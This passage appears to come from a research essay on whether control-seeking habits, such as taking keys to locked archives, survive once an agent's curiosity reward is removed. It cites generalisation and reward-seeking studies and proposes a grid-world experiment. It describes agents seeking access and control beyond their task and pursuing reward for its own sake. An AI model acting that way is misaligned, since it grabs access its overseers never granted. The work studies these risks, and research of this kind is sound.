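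The equation can account for a change afterwards, but it can't predict how a network will generalise, because ω has to be measured after the update. In one of the paper's experiments, a small language model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggestion from "another person". The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. The researchers measured how far wrong suggestions swayed the model, and the covariances added up over training closely matched the change they observed.

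*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) gives more direct evidence that old preferences persist. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in small mazes. Twelve agents trained on one goal, and another 96 trained on one goal for 3 million steps and then on a second for 3 million more. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

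The agents' choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would favour in about 90 per cent of held-out test pairs. Agents with two goals still valued the first goal's features after the second stage, even when the second goal didn't share them. When the two goals shared a feature, such as a shape, the agents came to value it more strongly and valued the new goal's other feature less than they otherwise would have.

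Something similar could happen with access. If keys help the robot during its curious phase and again in its later task, the second phase would strengthen a preference that was supposed to disappear. But Brown and Young's agents were rewarded for reaching objects, not for curiosity, and a preference for crosses is much simpler than a preference for control. In the runs where the old preference persisted, the second-stage mazes also contained only the new goal, so an agent that still preferred the old object never encountered it and lost no reward. A second phase that included useless keys might remove more of the preference.

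Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper also tests the framework on several training set-ups. A separate toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied training makes an agent more likely to start seeking reward for its own sake. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant however rare it is at the start, but the rarer it is, the more variety is needed.

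Neither work tests curiosity. But designers want the curious phase to be varied, and if the toy model's result carries over to an agent's habits, a long and varied phase would favour a general strategy like "get access first", which works in many rooms, over "take the key from the third hook", which works in only one.

### A world that changes later

Once its curiosity is removed, a system may stop noticing things. Suppose a robot without curiosity could spend a minute looking into a cupboard that might hold the fuse box. It estimates a 1 per cent chance that it will ever need the fuse box, and knowing where it is would then save an hour. Looking would save only 0.6 minutes on average, so the robot doesn't look. If someone then installs a faulty heater and the chance rises to 5 per cent, looking would save three minutes on average. The robot will now look only if it knows about the heater,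 whereas a curious robot might have opened the cupboard months earlier without any practical reason.

One reply, suggested by Byrnes's reasoning, is that a capable system should learn that out-of-date knowledge leads to failure, and so check for changes. In the same way, a chess program needs no special reward for keeping its queen, because it learns that losing the queen tends to lose the game. Learning from failure works when failures are frequent and the system can tell what caused them, but less well when a change is rare and comes without warning. The system must also be capable enough, and Byrnes doesn't offer a test for when it is. Removing the drive too early leaves the system ignorant, but waiting gives habits longer to form.

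The designer could also turn the curiosity drive back on when performance drops. But the agent would by then know about keys, locks and supervisors, so it would be better able to act on the renewed incentive to seek control. Calling in a human mentor for the new exploration would avoid this.

### An experiment on removal

Nobody seems to have run the test that would settle how much control-seeking survives once the curiosity reward is removed, though it would be simple in a grid world. One group of agents would get a curiosity reward in offices where the archive is locked and the key is within reach. A second group would get the same reward and the same facts, but with the archive open. Both groups would then train without the curiosity reward on a task that needs neither the key nor the archive. A third group of new policies would train on that task inside the first group's world model.

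The researchers would then leave a key beside a locked archive, tell the agent what was inside, and vary the contents.

| What the archive holds | Agent with a habit of taking keys | Agent that wants the key only for its task | Agent that is still curious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Takes it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| New facts with no bearing on the task | Takes it | Leaves it | Takes it |
| A fact that a new task requires | Takes it | Takes it | Takes it |

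The last row tests whether the agent can still use a key when it has a reason to. If the first group took the key from beside an empty archive more often than the second, the difference would come from learning in a world where knowledge was locked up. If the third group didn't take it, deleting the explorer would have worked, at least against habits. Repeating the tests during the task phase would show whether the habit fades. Adding useless keys to that phase for half the agents would show whether it fades faster when it hurts performance.

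The experiment would need many agents, because two agents trained in the same way can turn out differently. The researchers would need about 290 agents in each group, each tested once, to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a rate of 30 per cent from one of 20 per cent. Brown and Young trained 298 agents in all for their mazes, so training this many is feasible for small agents, but hardly for large language models.
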